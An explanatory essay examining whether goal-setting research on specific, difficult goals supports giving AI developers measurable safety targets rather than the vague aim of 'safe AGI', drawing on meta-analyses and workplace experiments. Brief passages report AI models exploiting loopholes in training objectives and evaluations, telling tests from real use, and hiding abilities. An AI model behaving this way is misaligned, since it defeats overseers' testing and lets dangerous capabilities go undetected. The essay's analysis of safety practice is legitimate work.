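# Goal-setting theory and AI safety: do specific, measurable targets outperform vague aims such as "safe AGI"?

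## What exactly is being compared?

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory, which explains human motivation, from experiments in laboratories and workplaces. Its best-known finding is that people who are committed to a specific, difficult goal perform better than people who are only told to do their best. Many people in the AI industry describe their purpose as "safe AGI", which specifies neither a level of safety nor a date. If the theory also holds for AI companies, those that commit to specific, measurable safety targets should do better than those that keep the vague aim.

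No known experiment has compared specific targets with vague aims inside an AI company. Any answer has to be inferred from studies of people in other kinds of work, and the argument changes depending on which targets and aims are compared.

### Safe AGI and the companies that pursue it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean "AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sets a higher bar, "generally smarter than humans". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) consider the term too contested to guide a field.

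Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Safety includes alignment, as well as preventing people from stealing a model or deliberately misusing it to get help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

AI developers here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. These frameworks commonly set thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone plan a cyberattack, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

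A company can have a framework and still not belong on the "specific" side of the comparison. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded review of the leading developers, found that newer frameworks were more complete than earlier ones but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. If a threshold has no number, the company has to judge at the time whether a model has crossed it.

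### Three levels of aim

The broadest aims, such as "safe AGI", belong to a whole field. In 2017 AI researchers who had met at Asilomar in California published a list of principles, the first of which gives the purpose of AI research as "to create not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) describes all the other principles as deriving from that one. Nine years later, the Singapore agenda similarly covers research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". No single organisation assigns or checks these aims, and their wording doesn't tell a researcher how beneficial, trustworthy or safe would be enough.

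A company's mission is narrower, because one organisation has adopted it and its board and staff can invoke it. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* (2026) gives the company's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* recounts that OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 described the mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity", while a filing from late 2025 left out "safely". Gioino (2026) reported concern in *Fortune* that the company would give safety less weight now that investors hold a share of its profits, although OpenAI's policy agenda still lists resilience to new risks among its principles. The missing word matters less to this comparison than one might expect, because the old mission promised more than the new one but was no more specific. It named no level of safety and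 no test by which an outsider could say that OpenAI had fallen short.

Safety targets are at the narrow end. Each states a result or action, with a test of completion and usually a date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists several. One, due on January 1, 2027, is a system for detecting misuse that "conducts effective investigations with minimal or no human involvement". Another commits the company to publish a policy proposal by December 15, 2026. The first target is less exact than the second because someone has to decide what makes an investigation "effective", while anyone can check whether a proposal has been published.

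A developer can hold all three kinds of aim at once. Anthropic and OpenAI both have missions as well as internal plans, so the choice is rarely between "safe AGI" and a list of targets. Goal-setting theory bears on the narrower question of whether people who work under a broad aim do better when someone also gives them specific targets.

### The vocabulary of goals

Goal specificity is how exactly a goal states what counts as reaching it. Goal difficulty is how much performance the goal demands. The two vary separately. "Run five kilometres in 25 minutes" is specific and, for most beginners, hard. "Cover five kilometres in two hours" is just as specific but easy for almost anyone. "Become a really fast runner" is hard and vague. The distinction matters for AI companies because a safety target can be precise and measurable but trivially easy, whereas Locke and Latham's finding is about goals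 that are both specific and difficult.

In the experiments, the "vague goal" is usually a do-your-best goal, an instruction to perform as well as possible with no stated level. A parent sets one by saying "do your best" before a spelling test, whereas asking for 18 words out of 20 would be a specific goal. A do-your-best goal is an imperfect stand-in for "safe AGI", because an engineer who reads that AI should benefit humanity lacks the information and feedback the child has. The child knows who is asking and what the test consists of, and will get a mark by the end of the week.

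Goals can also be divided into performance goals and learning goals. A performance goal is to reach a stated result, such as 21 percent of a market. A learning goal is to find or master ways of doing a task, such as identifying six workable strategies for winning customers. In safety work, "bring harmful answers below one in ten thousand test questions" would be a performance goal, and "find four independent ways to detect a model that hides its abilities" would be a learning goal. Both kinds can be specific and difficult, so arguing for specific targets leaves open which kind to set.

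Goal commitment is how determined a person is to reach a goal rather than lower or abandon it. Someone who gives up a New Year's resolution in February has lost that commitment. Feedback is information about progress towards the goal, such as the count on a walker's step counter. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something that matters but is hard to measure. Schools, for example, use exam grades as a proxy for learning.

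AI researchers also use "goal" to mean a training objective, a numerical measure that engineers repeatedly adjust a model to score higher on. A training procedure cannot run on "do your best", because without a number it has no way to tell which adjustments are improvements. Goal-setting theory does not cover this kind of goal. It is about people, who can understand a vague request and either try hard at it or give up. Evidence that models exploit flaws in their training objectives therefore neither supports nor undermines the theory.

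This restriction has begun to matter in practice. Casper and colleagues report that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. Where that happens, goal-setting theory still applies to the people who choose the tasks and judge the results, but not to the work the AI systems do in between.

### What an effect size says

Psychologists report the benefit of a goal as an effect size, usually the statistic d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

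d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people with a specific goal solve 55 puzzles on average, people with a do-your-best goal solve 50, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10. Then d = 5/10 = 0.5. The division removes the units, so researchers can compare a study of puzzles with a study of sales or logging.

A more intuitive number follows from d. Pick one person at random from each group and ask how likely it is that the one from the better group has the higher score. The difference between the two scores has an average of d standard deviations. It also varies more than a single score does, since both people vary: the variances add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of one score. If scores follow the normal, bell-shaped curve with the same spread in both groups, then

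probability = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. For d = 0.5, d/√2 is about 0.354 and the probability is about 64 percent. A coin toss would give 50.

| d | Chance that the person from the better group scores higher | Overlap of the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 32% |

The last row is roughly the height difference between young men and young women. East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note on the statistic, works through this example using average heights of 69.7 and 64.3 inches. Effects of half a standard deviation are much harder to see in individuals. *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a methods paper about telling liars from truth tellers, uses d = 0.5 as an example of an effect that looks respectable but sorts individuals poorly.

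Such an effect can still be important. Lakens (2013) points out in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that the customary labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8) are arbitrary, and that an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would have large consequences even with a d of only 0.1. Lakens also warns that pooled estimates may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

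The conversion to a probability can also be inaccurate. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, generated thousands of pairs of artificial samples and found that d stayed accurate when scores were lopsided or one group varied more than the other, but the probability often did not. Output at work can easily be lopsided, with a few people producing far more than the rest, so 64 percent is best read as "somewhat under two in three".

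The figure would still be 64 percent if a specific goal raised every person's score by half a standard deviation, so it is not the share of people whom such a goal helps. It is also not the chance that an AI developer with specific targets will be safer than one without, because the formula uses the spread among individuals in the studies, and nobody has measured the corresponding spread among AI companies.

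### Two ways to underperform

Saying that vague aims "underperform" can mean either that people who have them score lower on the measured task or that the aims do less to reduce risk. Goal-setting experiments test the first, since the experimenter picks a task and counts the results. Most people who ask whether "safe AGI" is too vague a goal mean the second.

An invented case shows how performance on a target can differ from safety. Two teams each have six months to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The first must get it to refuse 99 percent of a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous requests. The second is told only to make the model as safe as it can. At the end, the first team's model refuses 99 percent of the list and the second team's refuses 93 percent, so the second team has done worse by the measure used in the experiments. Whether its model is more dangerous depends on how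 closely the list resembles what a determined attacker would type, and on what the second team did with its time. It may have noticed that attackers split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces that aren't on the list, or it may have worked without clear direction.

Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. In the glossary of Casper and colleagues, verification answers the question "did I build the system right?" and validation answers "did I build the right system?" A team that hits its target has an answer to the first question, but it has an answer to the second only if the target was a good proxy for the danger.

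Test results may be a particularly poor proxy for safety in AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer might therefore meet a target for test results in good faith without reducing the risk. Published commitments are an even less direct measure of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, but notes that the documents don't show whether developers follow their commitments in practice.

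None of this favours the vague aim. If the list of 1,000 requests is a poor guide to danger, so is the second team's score of 93 percent, and "as safe as we can" gives that team no other way to measure its progress. To draw a conclusion about risk from the experiments, one has to show that specific goals raise scores in work like AI safety research and, separately, that changes in the scores reflect changes in risk.

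## What does goal-setting theory predict about specific and difficult goals?

Goal-setting theory predicts that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when they are told to do their best. It also predicts that the harder the goal, the better they perform, up to the limit of their ability.

Locke and Latham's 2002 review of the theory supports both predictions with several meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many studies. Depending on the meta-analysis, people with difficult goals outperformed people with easy goals by 0.52 to 0.82 standard deviations (d), and people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80. The second range means that someone with a specific, difficult goal has a 62 to 71 percent chance of outscoring someone told to do their best.

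Locke and Latham write that "when people are asked to do their best, they do not do so". Their explanation is that each person has to decide what counts as their best, and many settle for less than they could manage. A specific, difficult goal sets the standard for them. A child who would have been content with 12 correct spellings out of 20 can't count 12 as a success if the goal is 18.

### A goal for logging trucks

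The theory's best-known workplace example involves underloaded logging trucks. Latham and Baldes (1981), in *The ‘Practical Significance’ of Locke’s Theory of Goal Setting*, followed 36 trucks at six logging operations for 12 consecutive months. A student's summary of the study, *The Practical Significance of Lockes Theory of Goal Setting* (2023), places the operations in Oklahoma. Crews there cut down trees, dragged them to a loading point and trucked them to a mill, which weighed the load.

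The trucks had been carrying about 60 percent of the legal weight limit. Once the crews had a goal of 94 percent, loads began to rise immediately and reached about 90 percent. The company's accounts indicated that the same increase without a goal would have required extra spending.

Latham and Baldes, who both worked for the timber company Weyerhaeuser, compared performance before and after the goal was set. Another change at the same time could therefore have contributed, although a gradual one, such as growing experience, would not explain an immediate jump.

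The case was also unusually favourable to goal setting. The crews already knew how to load a truck, the mill's scale measured every load, and heavier legal loads were exactly what the company wanted. The crews also had plenty of room to improve, since a crew that loads trucks to 60 percent of the limit can do much better without learning anything new. Nobody knows how much AI safety teams could improve in this way. If their members already work about as hard and as well as they can, a target would help them less.

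### How a goal changes what people do

Locke and Latham describe four mechanisms. A goal directs attention to whatever counts towards it and away from other things. It raises effort, because a high standard takes more work than a low one. It makes people persist, so a crew whose truck is at 85 percent has a reason to add another log before driving off. It also leads people to use strategies they know or look for new ones, such as stacking the logs differently.

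Direction, effort and persistence help most when people already know how to do the work. Directing attention to a goal also takes it away from other tasks, so a crew with a goal for weight but none for maintenance may neglect its chainsaws.

According to goal-setting theory, an assigned goal works by changing the person's own goal, the result they actually aim for. Kuljanin (2008), in *Disentangling the Effects of Goal Difficulty and Specificity*, asked students between rounds of a computer task what score they wanted next. These personal goals had a correlation of 0.89 with performance, where 1 would be a perfect match. The difficulty of the assigned goals had a correlation of only 0.39. Part of the gap probably arose because students could predict their next score from the one they had just seen, so the figures don't prove that personal goals caused the performance.

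A company's published aims may be a poor basis for judging it, because a researcher whose employer offers only "safe AGI" may privately have a harder and more specific goal than any target in another company's plans.

### The conditions

Locke and Latham attach conditions to their predictions. People must be committed to the goal and able to reach it, and they need feedback and adequate resources. The task must not be too complex for them, and the goal must not conflict with their other goals.

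The evidence for these conditions is uneven. In *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, Mento, Steel and Karren (1987) found three experiments that tested feedback by giving everyone a specific, hard goal but telling only some people how they were doing. Feedback improved performance by a large amount (d = 0.87), but the experiments had only 170 participants in total.

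Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017), in *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change*, found a very different result when they pooled randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a goal. Across 25 comparisons between people who had a goal plus feedback and people who had neither, the average effect was 0.01, or practically zero. With about 1,000 participants, the estimate was imprecise, and anything from −0.27 to 0.29 was plausible. Even 0.29 is far below what one would expect if feedback made goals much more powerful.

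Some evidence suggests that the benefit of a difficult goal depends on commitment to it. Kuljanin cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which this dependence explained about 3 percent of the variation in performance, which is respectable for an effect of this kind. But commitment may be hard to produce on demand. Epton and colleagues found a smaller effect in trials that also tried to strengthen commitment (0.20) than in trials that only set goals (0.34).

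Epton and colleagues warn that goals beyond people's ability may lower achievement, but they found only ten tests of such goals, too few to analyse. Meta-analyses disagree about whether task complexity weakens the effect. Epton and colleagues found no eligible trial that deliberately varied resources. This gap matters for AI companies because a safety team could have a clear target and believe in it, but lack the computing power or staff to reach it.

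### Difficulty raises the average, specificity narrows the spread

Most goal-setting experiments compare a specific, difficult goal with a vague one. If people given the specific, difficult goal do better, the experimenter can't tell whether its specificity or its difficulty made the difference. Locke, Chah, Harrison and Lustgarten tried to separate the two effects in a pair of experiments from 1989, which Kuljanin describes and criticises.

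In the first experiment, people pressed a key when a red light came on. One group had vague goals (respond as fast as possible, moderately fast or slowly), a second had ranges of times to aim for, and a third had exact times. The more specific the goal, the less people's reaction times differed from one another. The effect on average speed was much less clear. The exact goal for a fast response was a time that only the quickest tenth of "as fast as possible" responses had beaten, yet its advantage over the vague instruction was only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it.

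Kuljanin objects that the task doesn't clearly separate easy goals from difficult ones. Pressing a key after exactly half a second may well be harder than pressing it after three tenths of a second, so the slow goals treated as "easy" may not have been easy.

The second experiment avoided that problem. Students listed ways to improve their university's business programme. The researchers gave some the vague goal of listing a large number and gave others a specific target equal to the vague group's average, so the target demanded no more than people produced without it. Students with the specific target did no better. The vague group's average was higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

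Locke and colleagues concluded that a goal's specificity affects how much performance varies, while its difficulty affects how high it is. A vague goal is open to many interpretations, some demanding and some lenient. Making the goal specific removes most of these interpretations, including the lenient ones if the goal is difficult and the demanding ones if it is easy.

Replacing "safe AGI" with a measurable target would therefore improve an AI company's performance only if the target were set higher than what staff would have achieved without it. A specific but lower target could lead to worse performance than a vague aim, particularly among ambitious people.

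The experiments also use a strict standard for "difficult". Kuljanin reports that Locke advises experimenters to choose a goal that no more than 10 percent of participants can reach. A typical company that published ten safety targets of that difficulty should expect to miss about nine. Developers presumably want to keep the commitments they publish, so they have a reason to choose easier ones. By the theory's standards, the targets they are willing to promise publicly may therefore be too easy to motivate them well.

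### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Five engineers each spend a month looking for weaknesses in a model before its release. Their abilities are the same in every row of the table, and only the goal and their attitude to it change.

| Goal | Weaknesses found by each engineer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find as many as you can" | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
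| "Find 16" | 13, 15, 16, 16, 18 | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| "Find 8", and they stop there | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| "Find 8", and they carry on | 8, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 12.4 | 3.7 |

With the vague goal, each engineer settles on a personal standard, so their results vary widely. A goal of 16 weaknesses raises the results of engineers with lower standards, and the average rises by 3.6. A goal of 8 is just as specific. If the engineers stop when they reach it, their results are even more alike, but the average falls by a third and the best engineer finds 9 weaknesses instead of 18.

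The outcome also depends on how ambitious the engineers already were. If all five would have found at least 16 weaknesses under the vague goal, a target of 16 would have added little or nothing, and stopping at 8 would have cut their output by at least half.

The last row shows what happens if people treat the target as a minimum. Only the engineer who would have found 6 does anything differently, so the average barely moves. That small change could still be valuable in safety work. If one careless team can release a dangerous model, a company may care more about its worst result than its average, and an easy minimum that everyone meets improves the worst result.

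### Do people stop at an easy target?

Kuljanin's own experiment bears directly on the two "Find 8" rows. The analysis included 480 students, who classified contacts on a screen in a radar simulation, gaining 100 points for each correct decision and losing 100 for each wrong one. Each student received one of four goals. The two specific goals were 1,700 points, the 90th percentile of scores in a pilot, and 800 points, the 10th percentile. The other two were "get a high score" and "get a low score". Every student saw their score after each of the ten rounds.

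Locke and Latham's theory predicts that the students aiming for 1,700 would perform best. Instead, they did about as well as those aiming for 800 and those trying to get a high score. Only the students told to get a low score did worse. Specific goals did narrow the spread of scores, as Locke and colleagues had found.

The students with the easy target evidently didn't stop at 800. Kuljanin suggests that they saw it as a marker to pass, whereas the students in the 1989 listing experiment, who were told to name "exactly" two, three or four improvements, may have taken the instruction literally. The wording of an easy target may determine whether people treat it as a minimum or a maximum.

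Epton and colleagues also found that, across 45 tests, people with easy goals outperformed control groups with a vague aim or none by an average d of 0.25. Moderate goals had the same effect, and difficult goals had a larger effect, 0.45. Epton and colleagues counted a goal as easy if it was no higher than people's usual performance or if more than half of them reached it. The benefit from easy goals counts against the more pessimistic version of the worked example.

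It is uncertain whether this carries over to a company. Kuljanin's students had to play every round to the end and had nothing else to do with the time. Engineers who reach a safety target can move to another project, and their manager may want them to. Mento and colleagues left three studies out of one analysis because the researchers had told people with easy goals to stop working once they reached them, which would have made difficult goals look more effective than they were. Excluding those studies made sense for a meta-analysis, but a company that only cares whether a target is met gives its staff much the same instruction.

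### Vague goals or missing feedback?

The "get a high score" and 1,700-point groups scored equally, which also raises the possibility that do-your-best groups in other experiments did worse at least partly because they lacked clear feedback. Kuljanin points out that in most goal-setting experiments, only people with specific goals got clear feedback on their scores. People with do-your-best goals either got no scores or got scores from work periods of different lengths, which made it hard to tell whether they were improving.

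Locke recommended this design because people who can see their scores tend to set themselves a number to beat, and then no longer have a vague goal. The design makes sense for testing the theory, but its findings are harder to apply to a workplace, where few employers would hide people's results to keep their goals vague.

A single master's thesis can't overturn decades of research, and this one has weaknesses. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, "get a low score" is an unusual instruction, and Kuljanin excluded 46 students for scoring so badly that they seemed to be ignoring the instructions. Kuljanin also acknowledges that Locke and colleagues got the same results in 1989 when they gave feedback to people with vague goals. But Kuljanin's explanation is plausible, and it suggests that two kinds of safety team could respond differently to a specific target. A team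 that regularly sees how often attackers break its model's safeguards resembles Kuljanin's students, and might do nearly as well if told to make the model as robust as possible. A team working on a danger that nobody can measure is closer to the people in the usual do-your-best group. It might gain more from a specific target, but it may be impossible to write one.

Other studies also have trouble isolating the effect of specificity. Schmidt (2008), in *Learning and Performance Goals*, argues that researchers have consistently confounded specificity with the type of goal they set, making it unclear how much each contributes to the effect.

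### How strong is the evidence overall?

The table gives the main results of the two meta-analyses. Their comparison groups differ slightly, because Mento and colleagues (second row) combined people who had general goals, do-your-best goals or no goal.

| Comparison | d | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard against easy goals (Mento and colleagues) | 0.58 | 70 studies |
| Specific, hard goals against vague or no goals (Mento and colleagues) | 0.44 | 49 studies |
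| The same, laboratory studies only | 0.57 | 26 studies |
| The same, field studies only | 0.35 | 23 studies |
| Any goal against do-your-best or no goal (Epton and colleagues) | 0.34 | 384 tests |

Mento and colleagues thought the results were regular enough to be a candidate for a scientific law, and saw little point in replicating them further. But they drew mainly on published work from 1966 to 1984, which may have inflated their estimates. They also had ties to Locke, who helped develop the theory. He had run experiments with Mento and commented on a draft.

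The field result is the most relevant to companies. Its d of 0.35 means that a person with a specific, hard goal has about a 60 percent chance of outscoring someone without one, compared with 66 percent in the laboratory. Epton and colleagues instead found larger effects in workplaces than elsewhere, but they had only 30 workplace tests.

The effect of specific, hard goals also varies widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the goal-setting/performance literature*, a thesis that tested sixteen hypotheses drawn from Locke's early work, found strong support for the theory but also large variation in results, especially among experiments. After Mento and colleagues allowed for chance and measurement error, the standard deviation between studies was still about 0.17. If the true effects are normally distributed around a mean of 0.44, 95 percent of them lie between about 0.10 and 0.78, so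 the effect of a specific, hard goal may range from very small to large depending on the setting.

Epton and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They accepted only randomised trials, included unpublished dissertations, and counted an effect as zero when a study reported it as non-significant without giving data. They estimated an effect of 0.34 from 16,523 participants, below the 0.42 to 0.56 that they quote from earlier meta-analyses of specific goals.

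They also checked for publication bias by testing whether small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which would happen if small studies with null results tended to go unpublished. Small studies did tend to report larger effects. But the effect was 0.38 in the 69 comparisons with at least 35 people in each group, so chance results in small studies can't account for all of it, and the benefit of setting goals appears to be real but modest.

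It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from specificity, because Epton and colleagues analysed difficulty separately but not specificity. They found that goals had about the same effect whether the comparison group had a do-your-best goal or no goal. This suggests that asking people to do their best improves performance little more than giving them no goal. If "safe AGI" affects employees in the same way as a do-your-best goal, it probably does little to raise their performance.

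The trials studied conditions very different from AI development. Two thirds used university students, and about half set goals for cognitive tasks such as completing a maze. The search for studies ended in November 2015. On average, researchers measured the results two weeks after setting the goal, and none of the trials followed people for more than a year, so they did not test goals as long as a safety target that takes eighteen months to reach.

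Epton and colleagues found that goal-setting had a larger effect on outcomes that matched the goal directly (0.37), such as weight loss after a goal to lose weight, than on related but different outcomes (0.18), such as weight loss after a goal to resist certain foods. By analogy, we should expect a team whose goal is to make a model refuse a fixed list of dangerous requests to improve the model's score on that list more than its resistance to real attackers.

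## Does the prediction hold for work whose method is not yet known?

The logging crews already knew how to load a truck, so a goal only had to motivate them to do it. Much AI safety research has no known method. For instance, nobody has a reliable way to show that a model isn't hiding its abilities, and working harder at the wrong approach won't produce one. Specific performance goals tend to help less on tasks that people still have to figure out, and in some experiments they made people do worse.

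### Complexity roughly halves the benefit

In a 1987 meta-analysis, Wood, Mento and Locke grouped goal-setting studies by task complexity. People with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.77 standard deviations on the simplest tasks and 0.41 on the most complex. The chance that someone with a specific, difficult goal outscores someone told to do their best therefore falls from about 71 percent to 61 percent.

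Wood defines a task's complexity by how many separate actions and pieces of information it involves, how much the actions depend on one another, and how much these change over time. A large company's tax return is complex in the first two ways, yet an accountant knows how to complete it. Finding a way to detect deception in a model might take fewer steps, but nobody knows what they are. The drop from 0.77 to 0.41 is therefore only a rough guide to research, where the main obstacle is often not knowing the method.

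### Learning to direct air traffic

Kanfer and Ackerman (1988), in *Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill*, proposed that learning a new skill and checking one's progress towards a goal compete for attention. Beginners need all their attention to work out what to do, so a goal distracts them. Once they understand the task, they have attention to spare and a goal can raise their effort in the usual way.

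Kanfer and Ackerman tested this idea on 1,010 US Air Force trainees, who played air-traffic controller on a computer in ten-minute rounds. Every seven seconds, another plane asked to enter the holding pattern. The trainees had to land the planes on four runways while following six rules about things like wind, ice and fuel. They gained 50 points for each landing and lost 10 for each broken rule and 100 for each crash.

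In the first experiment, some trainees received a goal of 1,900 points after a single practice round, while the rest were told to do their best. That goal required at least 38 landings, and a typical trainee managed about 20 in the next round. The goal made no overall difference to landings or errors. By the tenth round, the more able trainees who had received the goal were slightly ahead, but Kanfer and Ackerman found this only in an analysis they had not planned.

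In the second experiment, trainees who received a goal of 2,200 points after four rounds then improved their scores more than trainees without a goal. The comparison group came from the first experiment, so this evidence is weaker than a single randomised trial. But *Stage of task learning as a moderator of the goal-performance relationship* (*Human Performance*, 1989) reported a similar result a year later. Specific, difficult goals led to better performance than do-your-best goals when people received them in the middle stages of learning.

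In Kanfer and Ackerman's third experiment, a goal helped trainees who had studied the rules of the task and hurt those who had only practised the keys. Before starting the full task, half the trainees spent about 40 minutes answering questions about the rules, and the other half practised key sequences. Kanfer and Ackerman then gave half of each group a goal of 2,200 points for the first three rounds. The benefit and the harm were both larger among trainees with lower scores on the armed forces' aptitude tests. Trainees who had practised the keys and had a goal also reported paying less attention to the task and having more unrelated thoughts.

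A small difference in knowledge was apparently enough to reverse the effect. On a 14-point written test of the rules, trainees who had studied them averaged 5.7 and the others averaged 4.8.

The goal was also very ambitious for beginners. It required at least 44 landings, whereas trainees without a goal averaged 12 in their first full round. But difficulty alone can't explain the harm, because the same goal helped the trainees who knew the rules.

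Later accounts can make the harm sound more general than it was. Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004), in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*, write that high goals lowered performance when people lacked the knowledge or skill for the task. That fits the trainees who had only practised the keys, but in the first experiment near-beginners did about as well with a goal as without one.

### More searching, worse predictions

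According to goal-setting theory, one way goals help is by leading people to use strategies. Seijts and Latham (2005), in *Learning versus performance goals*, give the example of truck drivers at Weyerhaeuser who had a goal for the number of trips they made each day. The drivers began using radios so that a truck was always at the logging site when a load was ready. They had found a better way of working, but they already knew how to use a radio and drive a truck.

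Searching for strategies can hurt performance when people don't know what works. Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989), in *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, had students predict share prices from three pieces of information about each company. In the first experiment, 34 students made predictions for 100 companies. Some had a goal of coming within $10 of the actual price, and the others were told to do their best. Two further experiments, with 88 and 30 students, varied the difficulty of the goal and the formula behind the prices. Overall, specific, difficult goals made students search more for strategies and predict less accurately.

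Seijts and Latham suggest that a demanding performance goal makes some people so anxious to do well that they search unsystematically. For example, a student with such a goal might give most weight to a company's sales and miss the price by $15. If she changes the weights after every miss, she never keeps one set long enough to find out how good it is. A classmate without a target might use the same weights for 20 companies before adjusting them. A safety team that must detect 95 percent of a model's deceptive answers by June could make the same mistake by dropping each approach as soon as the first results are disappointing.

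### A phone company with three possible goals

If performance goals can distract people who are still learning, a goal about learning might work better. Seijts and colleagues tested this with 170 final-year business students. Each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year, and started with 7 percent of the market. They made decisions in ten areas, including prices, advertising, finance and alliances with other companies.

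The simulation followed the history of the US industry. For the first eight years, competition was regional and five strategies worked well, such as buying licences in every available market and adding radio capacity. Deregulation then made those strategies less effective, and the best options became controlling costs and forming alliances that gave a company wide geographic coverage. Students received several warnings that deregulation was likely, but they had to work out for themselves how to respond.

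Seijts and colleagues randomly assigned each student one of three goals. They told 59 students to do their best to win market share and 61 to reach at least 21 percent by the end. The remaining 50 had a learning goal, to identify and implement at least six strategies for winning market share. The table shows each group's average market share, in percent.

| Goal | Year 2 | Year 8 | Year 13 | Average of the three | Students who reached 21 percent |
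|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 6.68 | 5.99 | 7.50 | 6.72 | 6 of 59 |
| Reach 21 percent | 6.72 | 5.60 | 6.44 | 6.25 | 1 of 61 |
| Find and use six strategies | 7.71 | 8.97 | 11.12 | 9.27 | 8 of 50 |

Only the students with the learning goal gained much market share. Those who aimed for 21 percent ended with less than they started with, and only one of them reached that target. Six of the students told to do their best reached 21 percent.

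The averages and standard deviations give the learning goal an advantage of d = 0.58 over the performance goal and 0.47 over the do-your-best goal. These effects are about as large as those in ordinary goal-setting experiments. The performance goal and the do-your-best goal did not differ significantly. The difference between 8 of 50 and 6 of 59 could easily be due to chance.

In their 2005 article for managers, Seijts and Latham write that the learning goal led to almost twice the market share of the performance goal. The ratio in the original figures was smaller, about 1.5 on average and 1.7 in the final year.

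### Why the learning goal won

Students with the learning goal spent an average of 102 minutes on the simulation, compared with 91 for the 21 percent group and 95 for the do-your-best group. They also requested about 40 percent more market information than the 21 percent group, even though each request cost their company $25,000. From one report, a student could learn that dropped calls at peak hours were the main reason customers changed provider, which was a good reason to buy more radio capacity.

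Confidence seems to have mattered too. Students with the learning goal felt more capable of winning market share. More confident students tended to seek more information and perform better, and better results made them more confident. Commitment to the 21 percent goal fell from 3.77 to 3.28 on a five-point scale, which Seijts and colleagues attribute to students' failure to reach it. Commitment to the learning goal fell less, from 3.92 to 3.71.

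The two goals also give people different information when things go badly. A student who has 6 percent of the market in year 8 and a target of 21 percent learns only that she is far behind. If her goal is instead to find six strategies, she can count the two she has and look for a third.

Part of the advantage may have come from the wording of the instructions. Only the learning-goal group read that thinking about strategies leads to higher performance. The simulation also rewarded using several strategies at once, so an instruction to use six was close to a hint about how to win. Seijts and colleagues did not count the strategies students used, so it is unclear whether students who found more did better.

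It is also unclear whether the learning goal helped because it was specific. On a five-point scale, students rated the learning goal 3.37 for specificity and the do-your-best goal 3.36. Seijts and colleagues suggest that people may call a goal "specific" only when it describes a result. But no group received a vague learning goal, such as "do your best to find good strategies", which might have worked just as well. In *Goal Setting in Teams*, four-person teams did better with a vague learning goal than with a specific one.

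Feedback may also explain why the 21 percent goal did poorly. Everyone saw their results after each round, as in Kuljanin's radar experiment, and this may have removed the advantage a specific goal usually has over a vague one. The complexity of the phone simulation may therefore explain only part of the result.

Two earlier experiments support the ranking, however. Seijts and colleagues report that in both, a learning goal led to the best performance on complex tasks, followed by a do-your-best goal and then a performance goal. In one, the performance goal led to better performance than the do-your-best goal when the task was straightforward. Latham worked on all three studies, so a replication by researchers with no stake in goal-setting theory would be valuable.

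Personality made more difference when the goal was vague. Among students told to do their best, those who enjoyed difficult tasks because they could learn from them tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.28), while those keen to prove their ability to others tended to perform worse (−0.36). Neither trait was significantly related to performance among students aiming for 21 percent. If the same is true of AI companies, those with only a broad aim depend more on hiring people who like to learn.

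### Scientists and engineers at work

Students playing an unfamiliar game are a poor substitute for experienced researchers. A 1978 field study by Latham, Mitchell and Dossett set goals for engineers and scientists in Weyerhaeuser's research and development division. *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance* (Latham, Steele and Saari, 1981) summarises the results. Employees who had helped to set their own goals performed better than colleagues who were told to do their best or were in the control group, but employees whose supervisors had assigned their goals did not.

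Seijts and Latham cite the study as evidence that specific, high goals work in highly complex jobs. They add that praise, public recognition and money made no difference to employees who had no goal. But the goals concerned performance appraisals, which rated employees' behaviour at work. An engineer might improve such a rating by meeting deadlines more reliably or keeping colleagues better informed, without discovering anything. Although the study is good evidence that goals can change how researchers behave, it is weak evidence that goals help them solve unsolved problems.

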